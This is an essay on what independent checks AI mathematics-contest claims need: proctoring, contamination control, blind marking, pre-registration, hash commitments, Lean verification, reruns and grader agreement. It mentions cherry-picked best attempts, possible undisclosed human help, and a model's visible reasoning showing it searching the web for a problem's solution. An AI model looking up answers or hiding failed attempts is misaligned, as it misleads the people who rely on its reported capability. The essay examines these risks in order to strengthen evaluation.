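# What independent verification a competition-style AI capability claim should require

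## What a competition-style claim says, and what has to be true for it to hold

A competition-style claim is a statement that an AI system achieved a certain result in a contest, or on tasks and rules that its developer borrowed from one. Developers have made such claims about chess, Go, poker, programming and mathematics. Outsiders usually see the score and sometimes the answers, and they disagree about how much more they need to see before they believe the claim.

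Suppose that a laboratory posts this notice a few days after the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians:

> Our new model, which we have not yet released, solved five of this year's six olympiad problems within the students' time limit. Three former medallists gave its proofs full marks, which amounts to a gold-medal score.

The laboratory publishes the five proofs, and every mathematician who reads them agrees that they are correct. Each of the six IMO problems is worth seven points, so the invented model scores 35 out of 42. Students work on the problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. The example is based on OpenAI's real announcement of July 2025, which Willison (2025) quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*.

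### The parts of the claim

The notice combines claims about the system, the tasks, the run conditions, the grader and the human comparison. Any of these claims could be false even if all five proofs are correct.

The phrase "our new model" suggests that a single program, which customers will one day use, produced the result. The laboratory might have taken three proofs from that model and two from a separate program that it built only for olympiad geometry. Even an honest laboratory can be unclear about which system it tested, because changes to the scaffolding (the prompts, tools and software around the model) can change the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which nine governments and the European Union support, advises outside testers to record the model version, the provider, the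 exact version of the test code and every relevant setting.

Retyping a task for the model can change it. An olympiad problem might require students to find every number with a certain property and prove that there are no others. If an employee retypes it as "prove that 4 is the only such number", the model is given the answer, and its proof is valid for either wording. Laboratories can have innocent reasons for rewording. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, published in Scientific American, that some AI entrants in 2025 needed the questions in a form that suited their models' language limitations.

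Run conditions are what the laboratory allowed during the attempt: time, computing power, tools, internet access, number of tries and human involvement. A researcher could have read a failed draft of problem 3, typed "the second lemma is false, try induction" and let the model finish, and no reader of the finished proof could detect that remark. Riehl reports that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said of the real 2025 results that his organisation could not validate the computing power or rule out human involvement.

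A claim can also be false when the graders are honest. If the laboratory sent its medallist graders four drafts of each proof and published whichever one they passed, the graders would have done some of the work credited to the model, because telling a sound proof from a merely plausible one is a good part of solving an olympiad problem.

The word "gold" refers to a rank among one year's students, so the score it requires changes from year to year. In 2026 the cutoffs were 29 points for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). One British student won gold with four complete solutions and a single point on a fifth problem. If the laboratory took its cutoff from a harder year, 35 points might earn only silver among the students who sat the same paper. A comparison with mathematicians in general would also be wrong, because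 an IMO gold medal doesn't show that someone can do research. Riehl quotes Kevin Buzzard, now a professor at Imperial College London, who recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help the research mathematicians there.

### Four kinds of claim

Even if every word of the notice is accurate, readers will draw different conclusions from it, and these need different evidence. Some will conclude that the model can solve olympiad problems, others that it does so reliably, and others that it does so under the conditions a student faces, or at some stated cost. A few will conclude from the missing sixth problem that there is a kind of mathematics the model cannot do.

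In a small test that illustrates the difference, an outside mathematician writes a new olympiad problem, shows it to nobody, and types it into the laboratory's system herself. She watches the model work without human help and return a complete, correct proof.

She now knows that the model can solve a problem of this sort, because luck might produce a right number but not two pages of valid argument. That holds however often the model fails, but she has learned little else. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) draws the same boundary for AI agents in general, treating one completed run as evidence of feasibility that leaves the success rate unknown.

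Let p be the model's chance of solving a problem of this difficulty on one attempt. A model with p = 0.05 would produce the success she saw one time in twenty, so by the usual 95% standard her test rules out only values of p below 0.05. If the model solves n fresh problems in a row, each equally hard and independent of the rest, the lower limit rises to 0.05^(1/n), which is about 0.74 after ten successes and reaches 0.95 only after 59. By the same method, the laboratory's own result of five out of six rules out success rates below about 42%.

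Evidence of reliability therefore has to come from repeated runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task several times and measured outcome consistency as (2p̂ − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. With only one run per task, p̂ has to be 0 or 1, so every system gets a perfect score, however erratic it is. A single sitting of a contest therefore can't show how consistent a model is. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They tested software agents, not olympiad provers, so the size of the gap may not carry over, but their results show that capability can improve without a comparable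 improvement in reliability.

The mathematician's test also doesn't show how much computing the laboratory used. Someone watching the screen can't tell whether one computer worked for four and a half hours or ten thousand did, although the larger run uses 45,000 machine-hours. "Within the students' time limit" is true in both cases. To support what most readers will take that phrase to mean, the laboratory has to state how much hardware it ran, for how long and with how many tries, and somebody has to check. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report how much reasoning effort they allowed, since more effort generally improves performance at a higher cost.

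The model's failure on problem six shows only that it did not succeed in one attempt with one set of prompts and tools. The software may have cut it off too early, or a differently worded instruction might have worked. Even ten failures in a row would exclude, at the same 95% standard, only success rates above about 26%, and only for that set-up. A claim that a model cannot do something covers every reasonable way of asking it, so the evidence depends on elicitation, the effort made to draw out the model's best performance. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. One fresh, unaided success is enough to overturn a claim of inability. Such claims are seldom boasts, but developers and evaluators do make them about dangerous abilities.

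### Terms for the safeguards

Examiners, medical researchers and cryptographers worked out most of the available safeguards long before anyone tested a language model, but their use in AI is patchy. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

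Proctoring means that someone independent of the developer supervises the attempt. In the invented case, a proctor would enter the six problems, control the only keyboard and record every input and output. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI evaluations lack the proctors, identity checks and appeals of important human exams, and proposes running every model in an identical sealed environment with tamper-evident logs.

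Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a system's training data or in anything it could look up. If problem 2 is a disguised exercise from an old training booklet that was in the training data, the model may have recalled the proof instead of finding it. The usual remedy is to use new questions. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set AI systems ten questions from their own research that they had never shared publicly.

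In blind grading, markers do not know whose answer they are marking. An organiser could retype the model's five proofs in the same format as the students' scripts and shuffle them together. Blinding matters because machine-written proofs fail in unfamiliar ways. The mathematician Daniel Litt warns in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that models will bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. A marker who knows that a machine wrote the proof may look harder for such mistakes than she would in a student's script, or fluent writing may make her less careful.

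Pre-registration means putting the test plan, the scoring rule and the intended claim in a dated public or escrowed record before the run. The invented laboratory would have recorded in June that it would enter one model, once, and report the total whatever it was. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) sets out a pre-registration procedure for AI evaluations that lets evaluators depart from the plan if they explain each departure. Public evidence of pre-registration is rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled public records for 635 benchmarks, and the field for a link to a pre-registration was empty in every one, though some plans may exist without a link.

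A hash commitment is a short published fingerprint of a file. Publishing it doesn't reveal the file, but it lets the file's owner prove later that the file existed at that time and hasn't changed since. The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which anyone can compute in an instant but nobody has a practical way to reverse. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 characters that begin 185f8db3, so even a change in capitalization is obvious.

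To commit to its plan before students sat the 2026 papers on 15 and 16 July, the laboratory would write a file specifying the model version, the two sessions, the single submission per problem and the scoring rule, with a long string of random characters at the end. On 14 July, it would run SHA-256 on the file and post the resulting 64 characters somewhere outsiders can verify the posting date, while keeping the file itself private. After the results, it would publish the file so that any reader could run SHA-256 on it and compare the output with the posted characters. If they match, the published plan is the one that existed on 14 July.

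The random string prevents others from guessing the file's contents. If the file held only a predicted number of solved problems, a rival could hash the digits 0 to 6 and see which one matched. The laboratory could also easily cheat by posting ten different commitments and later opening only the most flattering one, so outsiders need to know how many it made. A matching hash shows only that the plan existed when the hash was posted. Checking whether the laboratory followed the plan requires a proctor or logs.

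Those who set the questions can commit as well. Wohnig and colleagues want test writers to publish hashes of their questions and answers in advance, so that nobody can change them after seeing how a favoured model does. The First Proof mathematicians used encryption for a similar purpose. Scientific American reported that they uploaded encrypted solutions, to be unlocked just before midnight on 13 February 2026. Anyone with the key can recover the solution from an encrypted file, but nobody can recover it from a hash, so whoever posts a hash must keep the original safe.

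### Why developers use contests

Contests give a developer some of this without extra work. Each olympiad has six new problems written by outsiders, an advantage that most AI test results lack. Of the model-benchmark pairs that Reuel and colleagues examined, 98.2% had a result from only one party, and almost all the results lacked some basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test.

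A contest also comes with a human scale that people already understand. The top half of IMO contestants receive medals and about 8% receive gold, according to Google DeepMind's own announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). Newspaper readers understand "gold medal" without the explanation they would need for "71% on a benchmark". However, AI systems have reached the top of this scale. In July 2026 Huawei and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 students matched, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. An American investor, Deedy Das, said that he had given the same paper to four leading models and that all four scored 42 out of 42, so an olympiad score can no longer tell those models apart.

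Contests also attract publicity. Before the 2025 olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* supposed that developers must be weighing their chances of "pride and glory", and distinguished results that might generate hype from those that would tell researchers something new. Daniel Spielman, one of the First Proof mathematicians, told Scientific American that almost all the papers about people using language models come from the companies that make the models, and that the effect is "a bit of an advertisement".

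## The view that published answers are enough

A proof is valid or invalid whoever wrote it. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, an unknown clerk in India, sent his ideas to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, and Riehl writes in Scientific American that Hardy recognised Ramanujan's brilliance from the letter. Hardy didn't need to know how Ramanujan had worked. People who think that published answers are enough argue that if an AI laboratory posts five complete olympiad proofs, readers can likewise judge them without trusting the laboratory.

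The argument is stronger for proofs than for most test results. Checking a proof takes far less work than finding it, anyone with the training can do it, and rivals have every reason to look for a mistake. Outsiders can't check a percentage on a private benchmark this way. Developers also tend to release the model, or a better one, within months, and outsiders can then test it on the same problems. A laboratory that had exaggerated would have to explain why its customers couldn't get similar results. None of this needs help from the contest's organisers, who are busy running the exam for students.

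### OpenAI's claim of July 2025

OpenAI offered this kind of evidence on 19 July 2025, when its researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at that year's IMO. Wei said the model had worked under the students' rules and time limits, without tools or internet. It read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose. It solved the first five problems and produced no solution to the sixth, scoring 35 out of 42, the gold cutoff. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and agreed on the scores. OpenAI also published the proofs in a repository. Jiang (2025) raised the news in *openai claiming gold medal results*, on a forum for users of the proof checker Lean, and within an hour another member had linked to the repository.

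OpenAI did not enter officially. Its researcher Noam Brown said that the IMO had written about two months earlier to propose a version of the contest in the formal language Lean, and that OpenAI had declined because it was working on prose proofs. He said nobody had offered it a prose version. Google DeepMind, which reached the same score, had IMO coordinators mark its work. One coordinator said that the IMO's jury and markers found the timing of OpenAI's announcement rude to the students. Brown replied that OpenAI had waited until after the closing ceremony, as an IMO board member had asked.

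Outsiders could check a lot. They could read the proofs and, because the problems were also public, judge how much the score meant. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* used an olympiad expert's difficulty ratings to show that five of the 2025 problems were unusually manageable and that the sixth was among the hardest since 2000. Epoch AI concluded, without needing anything from OpenAI, that solving the five was mainly a step forward in reliability.

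Nobody outside OpenAI could check the run. OpenAI said that it would not release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months, so outsiders couldn't give it the problems again. The announcement did not include how much computing power the model had used or how many drafts it had written for each proof. Wei also said that on problem six the model "knew" it had no correct solution. That would be valuable, since a system that recognises its own failures is much easier to rely on. But if an employee had read a bad draft and held it back, the public would have seen the same five proofs and no answer to problem six.

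Other experts could repeat the marking, but it would take them some time. The computer scientist Ernest Davis compared the model's prose to an informal talk by an inexperienced speaker who keeps muttering reassurances to himself. Readers who doubted the three medallists' marking had to work through pages of this.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean removes most of that work. It is a programming language in which people or AI systems write a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a short list of axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as written follows from those axioms. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes this as a transfer of trust from the model to the kernel.

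Lean needs protection against cheating, because an author can add an axiom that assumes the hard part of the proof. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used a tool called Comparator to prevent this. Comparator builds the submitted file in an isolated environment, confirms that its theorem matches a trusted copy of the problem, permits only approved axioms and then has the kernel check the proof.

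Somebody still has to write the trusted copy, and the kernel cannot check whether the code expresses the olympiad's question. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the author declares the numbers as natural numbers, so a careless choice of number type could make a hard problem trivial. Joseph Myers, who maintains a public set of olympiad problems in Lean, warns in his *IMO Lean formalization conventions* of "the high risk of making mistakes in formal statements". For this reason, *Magenta* (2026), a system that attempted the 2026 olympiad, added a final check that counted a solution as complete only if the Lean statement and proof also matched the original problem and covered the whole prose argument.

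Even a faithful translation of a problem can reveal part of the solution. All five of the 2025 problems outside geometry asked contestants to determine an answer and prove it, and a translator can either leave the answer blank for the system to find or write it into the theorem. When Google DeepMind (2024) entered its AlphaProof system in an earlier olympiad, people translated the problems by hand, but the system had to find the answers itself. The start-up Harmonic posted Lean proofs of five of the 2025 problems. The kernel would have accepted these proofs whether or not Harmonic's system had received the answers with the questions, and Myers, replying to Meiburg (2025), in *Harmonic*, asked whether it had.

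In January 2025, Myers argued in *Suggested formalization conventions* that all entrants in a given year should use the same Lean version of the problems. That July, he posted his own version in *IMO 2025 problem statements* and wrote that developers who avoided any shared version had "earned criticism for evading comparability of their results". Two correct translations of a problem can differ in difficulty. Ralph Furman, a forum member, wondered whether the first problem of 2025 was easier when stated with whole numbers than with points in the plane. A developer that chooses a translation after seeing what its system can prove can choose the easier one without making an error that readers could identify. Agreeing on a translation before the contest prevents this.

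AxiomProver, built by the start-up Axiom Math, shows how much of a contest claim Lean can check. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that researchers give the system a problem in words, and it writes both the Lean statement and the proof. In January 2026 the company released proofs of all twelve problems from the December 2025 Putnam exam, an undergraduate contest. Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that an official Putnam proctor supplied the problems after each part of the exam had begun, and that the system solved eight within the exam time. The other four took several more days, and the company marks them with asterisks in its repository, *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*.

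The repository also gives the working time and the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, for each problem. Problem A3 took 165 minutes and 8 million tokens, and its proof runs to 1,333 lines. A sceptic doesn't have to read the proof, and can instead compare the much shorter formal statement with the exam question and let Lean's kernel check the rest. Zhao (2026), in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, notes that the company also reports a pass from SafeVerify, another tool for catching invalid submissions. Lean can confirm the proofs behind the claim that twelve problems were solved, but it cannot confirm the working times, so the claim that eight were solved within the exam time depends on Axiom Math's own records.

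AxiomProver did better still at the 2026 olympiad, where it was one of the four systems that Deedy Das reported as scoring full marks, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026). Zhang and colleagues later tested their own system on Axiom Math's Lean versions of the six problems, and it proved all six. Their result can therefore be compared with any other on the same statements. But a competitor wrote those statements, and Zhang and colleagues adopted them after the contest, so they fall short of what Myers asked for.

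### Rerunning the models

Two outsiders, Huang and Yang, soon reached gold level on the 2025 problems with models that anyone could use. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, they describe the scaffolding that made Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each check and revise their own proofs. Their result made OpenAI's claim more believable, though it was evidence about other models under other conditions.

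In 2026 the reruns came faster and covered more models. Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026), in *AutoFyn Technical Report*, gave that year's six problems to five models whose training had ended before the contest. They ran each model in its maker's own coding agent and again in AutoFyn, their own scaffolding, which repeats rounds of planning, proof-writing and review. A different leading model audited each run, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Full marks required a complete argument, and a proof missing an essential step got zero.

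Cline, which makes coding-agent software, ran eight models for *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked the proofs without being told which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro decided the score where their marks differed. The table shows the two sets of scores side by side. The AutoFyn team's figures for Opus, Sonnet and GLM are averages of three runs. The gold cutoff was 29.

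| Model | Maker's own agent | AutoFyn | Cline software, best attempts | Price of best run in Cline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 | not run | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 | not run | |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Kimi K3 | not run | not run | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | not run | not run | 30 | $0.12 |
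| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not run | not run | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | not run | not run | 30 | $1.07 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | not run | not run | 16 | $0.23 |

The original record of the first two columns of scores is the IMO-2026 repository that Hasan's company, SignalPilot Labs, keeps on GitHub. According to Hasan and colleagues, it holds every graded proof, every audit report and a trail of each run. Cline has also published the traces of its runs. A reader who doubts a score can therefore examine the run behind it, which nobody outside OpenAI could do in 2025.

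These reruns support the view on its main point. Two groups using different software and different markers both found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could solve essentially the whole paper, and their scores for GLM 5.2 in ordinary coding agents are almost identical. But GLM 5.2 rose from bronze to gold when only the scaffolding changed. Hasan and colleagues don't identify the cause, since the set-ups differed in running time, tools and access to outside material. Kimi K3 scored 35 in Cline's test, but Zhang and colleagues got Lean proofs of all six problems from it with scaffolding that added an independent reviewer. Someone else therefore needs more than a model's name and score to repeat the result.

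Time is harder to compare than points. Cline's table lists prices but no times. Hasan and colleagues caution that the length of an AutoFyn run does not measure how long the model needed, because the software can hold a session open until its budget expires.

The 12-cent gold medal is the weakest of these results. Cline made several attempts with every model and kept the best mark on each problem, so the 30 points may combine answers from different runs, while 12 cents is the cost of only one. The score is also just one point above the cutoff and depends on partial credit from AI markers. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) gives reason to distrust such credit. Its system, based on Nvidia's Nemotron model, officially entered the 2026 olympiad and also scored 30. Its developers' AI judges had credited its proofs of problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave those proofs one point each.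 Cline's markers gave DeepSeek V4 Flash a total of five points on the same two problems. Its proofs were different and may have deserved more, but at one point each its total would have been 27, a silver medal.

### What correct answers leave open

Published answers don't show who chose them. When OpenAI submitted solutions to the First Proof research questions, it disclosed in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it was presenting "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment", and that it had passed material back and forth between its model and ChatGPT for checking and style. Mathematicians could have found every error in the solutions without discovering either fact.

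Lean does not help here, and it makes discarded attempts easier to hide. Picking the best of several prose proofs takes mathematical judgment, but the Lean kernel can identify the one valid proof among a thousand failures with very little computation. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries, and its successful proof looks no different from one by a model that seldom fails.

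Published answers can also leave out failures on other problems. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten new mathematical results with Lean proofs and put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, remarked that there was no information on how many other problems had cost as much without being solved. That number doesn't affect whether the ten theorems are true, but a mathematician deciding whether to spend $2,000 on an eleventh problem would want to know it. An olympiad limits this kind of selection because everyone knows the paper has six problems, though a laboratory that does badly on all of them can still choose not to report its result.

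Defenders of the view can reply that such details soon stop mattering. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what its 35 points had cost in 2025, but a year later a public model could earn 42 for a few dollars. That is a good answer for someone asking whether AI can do olympiad mathematics at all. It doesn't help a reader who had to judge the claim in July 2025, or who wants to know whether that particular model worked unaided, because a different model's later success doesn't show how the earlier model got its result.

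Reruns also have to be quick. In 2025 Furman tested public models as soon as the problems leaked, because he knew no good way to stop them from looking up solutions. Replying to Myers, he reported that the Grok 4 app's visible reasoning showed it searching the web for the problem and its solution. A year later, Cline instructed its models not to use the internet, gave them no tool except one for submitting answers, and inspected the traces afterwards. Such measures can stop a model from searching, but they can't remove what it learned in training. The longer a laboratory waits to release its model, the greater the risk that the model has seen the questions before, which was the issue in the dispute over OpenAI's o3 model and the FrontierMath benchmark. By then the training data may include the proofs that the laboratory published to support its claim.

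## The view that the contest's own judges should mark the answers

Readers of a published proof can usually agree on whether it is correct, but they may disagree about how many of the seven points it deserves if it skips a step or misses one small case. The olympiad's judges decide this with a marking scheme, which they write for each problem and keep private. People who want these judges to mark AI entries argue that nobody else can give a machine's proofs a score comparable to a student's, because nobody else has the scheme or has applied it to hundreds of students' scripts.

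The argument matters most near a medal boundary. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both claimed exactly the 35 points needed for gold in 2025, so losing one point would have meant silver. If a strict marker had a 5% chance of finding a one-point gap in each of the five proofs, the chance that all five kept full marks would be 0.95^5, or about 77%. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs, while the IMO marked Google DeepMind's.

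### How the IMO sets a mark

The IMO calls its marking process coordination. Under its *Regulations* (2025), the host country appoints a chief coordinator, who oversees a separate team of coordinators for each problem. A problem captain leads each team. The teams prepare the marking schemes before the contest, and the Jury, made up of the national team leaders and a chair, approves them.

In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, vEnhance (2025), one of the coordinators, described this stage for a 2024 problem about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters. The coordinators first tried the problem themselves. They then worked out that every optimal strategy had to fit one narrow pattern, so they could predict what correct answers would look like. The first draft of the scheme took almost a whole day. It listed items from A to K, but only two mattered for almost all scripts: one point for the main idea of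 the easier case and one for the main idea of the harder case.

After the exam, the leader and deputy leader of each team read their own students' scripts, and the coordinators read the same scripts independently. Two coordinators then meet the leader and deputy. The leader makes the best honest case for each student, translating where necessary, and the coordinators try to hold every country to the same standard. Both sides sign a form once they agree on a mark. Unresolved disputes go to the problem captain, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the Jury. According to vEnhance, no dispute in 2024 came close to reaching the Jury.

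The IMO makes an exception for the host country because the host's coordinators might favour their own students. The leader and deputy leader of the country that proposed each problem coordinate the host team's scripts for that problem instead.

Even a careful marking scheme can miss mistakes that students make. In 2025 vEnhance worked on problem 3, which asks how fast a certain kind of function can grow. The coordinators spent a long time arguing about a deduction that probably no student made, and they failed to plan for several actual mistakes. One was an example that failed at only one value. The coordinators had to decide what mark it deserved and give that mark to everyone who had made the same mistake. The problem captain is responsible for this consistency. At EGMO 2020, a European girls' olympiad that also uses coordinators, three or four pairs of them worked on each problem under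 one captain.

An outsider who obtained the marking scheme would therefore still lack the decisions that the coordinators made while using it, and might also mark too generously. The 2025 scheme for problem 3 was so strict that vEnhance several times had to call over the captain to confirm this to a leader. Seven of the 35 points that each AI company claimed came from this problem.

### Google DeepMind's result and the laptops at dinner

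Luong and Lockhart announced on 21 July 2025 that Google DeepMind was in the first group of developers whose results IMO coordinators "officially graded and certified", using the same criteria as for students. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had read the official problem statements and written its proofs in ordinary prose within the students' time limit. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score of 35 in the announcement and said the graders had found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. The Express Tribune also reported that IMO judges had certified results from Google and other companies, in the first year that the contest officially coordinated with AI developers.

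A volunteer who helped to set and grade that year's problems described a much less formal process in a blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025). At a dinner just after the closing ceremony, employees of an AI company brought laptops to graders and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. The volunteer did not name the company, but said it was not the one that had announced its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals. The volunteer called claims that solutions were "officially graded" "misrepresentations at best", reasoning that consulting a couple of individual graders is very different from submitting work through a channel that the people in charge of problem setting and coordination have endorsed.

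Both accounts could be true, since several companies tested models that week and some may have had a more formal arrangement than others. Dolinar's confirmation shows that the head of the IMO endorsed Google DeepMind's score. It doesn't show whether pairs of coordinators worked through each proof with the official marking scheme and a problem captain, or whether one or two people read it quickly and approved it. Google DeepMind could have settled this by publishing how many people marked each proof, when they marked it and whether they used the official scheme.

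Official grading probably didn't matter much for Google DeepMind's five proofs. The proofs are public, and any competent grader should give a complete proof seven points. Official grading matters more when a proof has gaps. In 2026, the Nemotron developers' AI judges accepted two such proofs by their system, but the IMO's graders did not. With full credit for both, the system would have scored 42 instead of 30.

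Even proper marking could not establish how the companies had got their answers. Dolinar said, in a statement Riehl quotes in Scientific American, that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the computing power used, any human involvement and whether anyone could reproduce the results. SpaceDaily reported that the IMO described the companies as having "privately tested closed-source AI models". Google DeepMind accepted the limit on what the IMO had checked, noting at the end of its announcement that the IMO had confirmed the answers as complete and correct but had not reviewed the company's system, processes or underlying model.

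The IMO bars students from bringing books or papers into the exam room. Luong and Lockhart disclosed that they had given Gemini access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints on approaching IMO problems to its instructions. They did not say whether the model could consult the collection during the exam or had only learned from it beforehand. A coordinator who read the finished proofs would have given them the same marks in either case.

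### The official process in 2026

AI entrants at the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai followed a more orderly process to get their answers marked. Huawei took part by special invitation from the IMO, according to 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), a promotional article on a Chinese news portal. La Nación's *La IA obtuvo por primera vez la máxima calificación en Olimpiada* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, says that technology companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to return their answers by a deadline. Xiaohongshu (RedNote), which like Huawei scored 42, told reporters that it had submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading.

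This was a clear improvement on asking graders for marks at a dinner. Holding back the problems protected the students' exam from leaks, and the deadline limited how long a company could spend polishing its answers. But the news agency did not report how long the companies had. Four and a half hours for each paper would roughly match the students' conditions, while two days would leave time for many more attempts, much more checking, and human solutions to appear online.

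The rule on human help is equally hard to assess. The Standard quotes RedNote, an entrant, as saying that "any form of human intervention was strictly prohibited" during testing, but the quotation doesn't identify who enforced the ban. Unless the IMO had staff beside the engineers or controlled the computers, it had to take the companies' word that they had complied.

The IMO supervises its student contestants closely, but its published regulations contain no rules for AI entrants. For 2026, it specified that nobody could enter the exam room after 9:00, that two members of the same team could not leave it at the same time, and that nobody could leave during the last fifteen minutes. A chief invigilator reports to the Jury on how the exam went, and the Jury can disqualify a contestant or a whole team.

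The students' results also appear on an official scoreboard, while Huawei and RedNote announced their own, which led to some confusion over which company was first. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credited RedNote with the first perfect score. On the same day, 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, credited Huawei. An official list of AI entrants with their marks for each problem would have settled this, and it would also have included any company that did badly and chose not to announce its result.

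### Marking without knowing the author

IMO grading isn't blind, because the leader who argues for a script knows whose it is and the coordinators know which country it came from. The system depends on having two sides with different interests, and an AI entry has no obvious equivalent of a team leader. If a company's employee takes that role, the coordinators face an advocate with a commercial interest in the mark. If nobody does, the AI's script goes through a different procedure from the students' scripts.

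Blind grading would avoid the choice by treating human and machine scripts identically. For each problem, an organiser could select student scripts with a range of official marks. Typists would put these and the AI proofs into the same plain format and language, and replace the names with random codes. Two markers would then independently mark every script using the official scheme, and the organiser would reveal who wrote each one only after recording all the marks. Before relying on the marks for the AI proofs, the organiser could check whether the blind markers had reproduced the students' official marks.

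The IMO would have to cooperate. Until it approves the results, only participants, observers and people the host has invited may see students' solutions. The extra marking would be modest, since ten AI entrants would add ten scripts per problem to the 666 from the 2026 students.

Students' scripts can be hard to type up accurately. vEnhance handled scripts in Bulgarian, Persian, Mongolian and several other languages in 2025, and often had more trouble with the handwriting than with the language. On problem 3, it mattered whether a student's statement was about some prime, all sufficiently large primes or all odd primes. A typist or translator who guesses wrongly could create or close a gap in the proof.

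Even when every script is in the same typeface, style can also reveal the author. OpenAI's 2025 proofs were full of reassurances that few students would write down. An editor could rewrite all the proofs in one style, but an editor who understands a proof well enough to rewrite it may also fix its errors without noticing. It is safer to leave the wording alone and test whether the blinding worked. After marking, say, twenty student proofs and twenty machine proofs, each marker would guess which were which. Someone guessing at random would get 27 or more of the 40 right only about 2% of the time, so a marker who did that well could probably recognise the machine proofs.

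Blinding can still be useful when a marker recognises machine prose, because she may not know which company's machine wrote it. If the entries reach her through an office that assigns the codes, she also doesn't have to mark them in front of a company employee who wants a high score.

### How closely markers agree

Coordination produces one agreed mark, so a reader can't tell whether everyone gave a seven immediately or settled on it after an hour of argument. To measure agreement, an organiser would need to keep the marks people gave before discussing them. Neither Google DeepMind's announcement nor the news agency's account of the 2026 results includes such figures.

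Even an independent evaluation can leave readers unsure what the marks mean. MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics contests, gave the 2025 olympiad to models that were already public. Riehl wrote in Scientific American that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 all failed to produce "a single completely correct solution". Yet vEnhance, discussing the same evaluation, wrote that problem 3 was the only one that any public model had solved consistently. These descriptions conflict unless a proof can count as solved while narrowly missing full marks. That is quite possible when the marking scheme is harsh, which is a good reason to publish the mark out of seven for every attempt instead of a count of problems solved.

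High agreement figures can hide consistent errors in marking. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, had an AI system mark handwritten papers from a university computer graphics course. On a sample of twenty papers, its total marks had a correlation of 0.97 with the lecturer's, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, but they were too high by an average of 0.68 marks out of 20. Correlation doesn't detect this sort of error, because adding one mark to every paper leaves it unchanged. On the IMO's 42-point scale, the same error would be about 1.4 points, enough to turn a high silver into a gold.

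When the system marked fifteen papers twice, a week apart, its marks were also highly consistent, with a reliability score of 0.96 out of 1. But consistent marks can still be generous. AlGhamdi was the only human marker, so the study can't show how much two lecturers would have differed. Short answers about computer graphics are also very different from olympiad proofs written by a machine.

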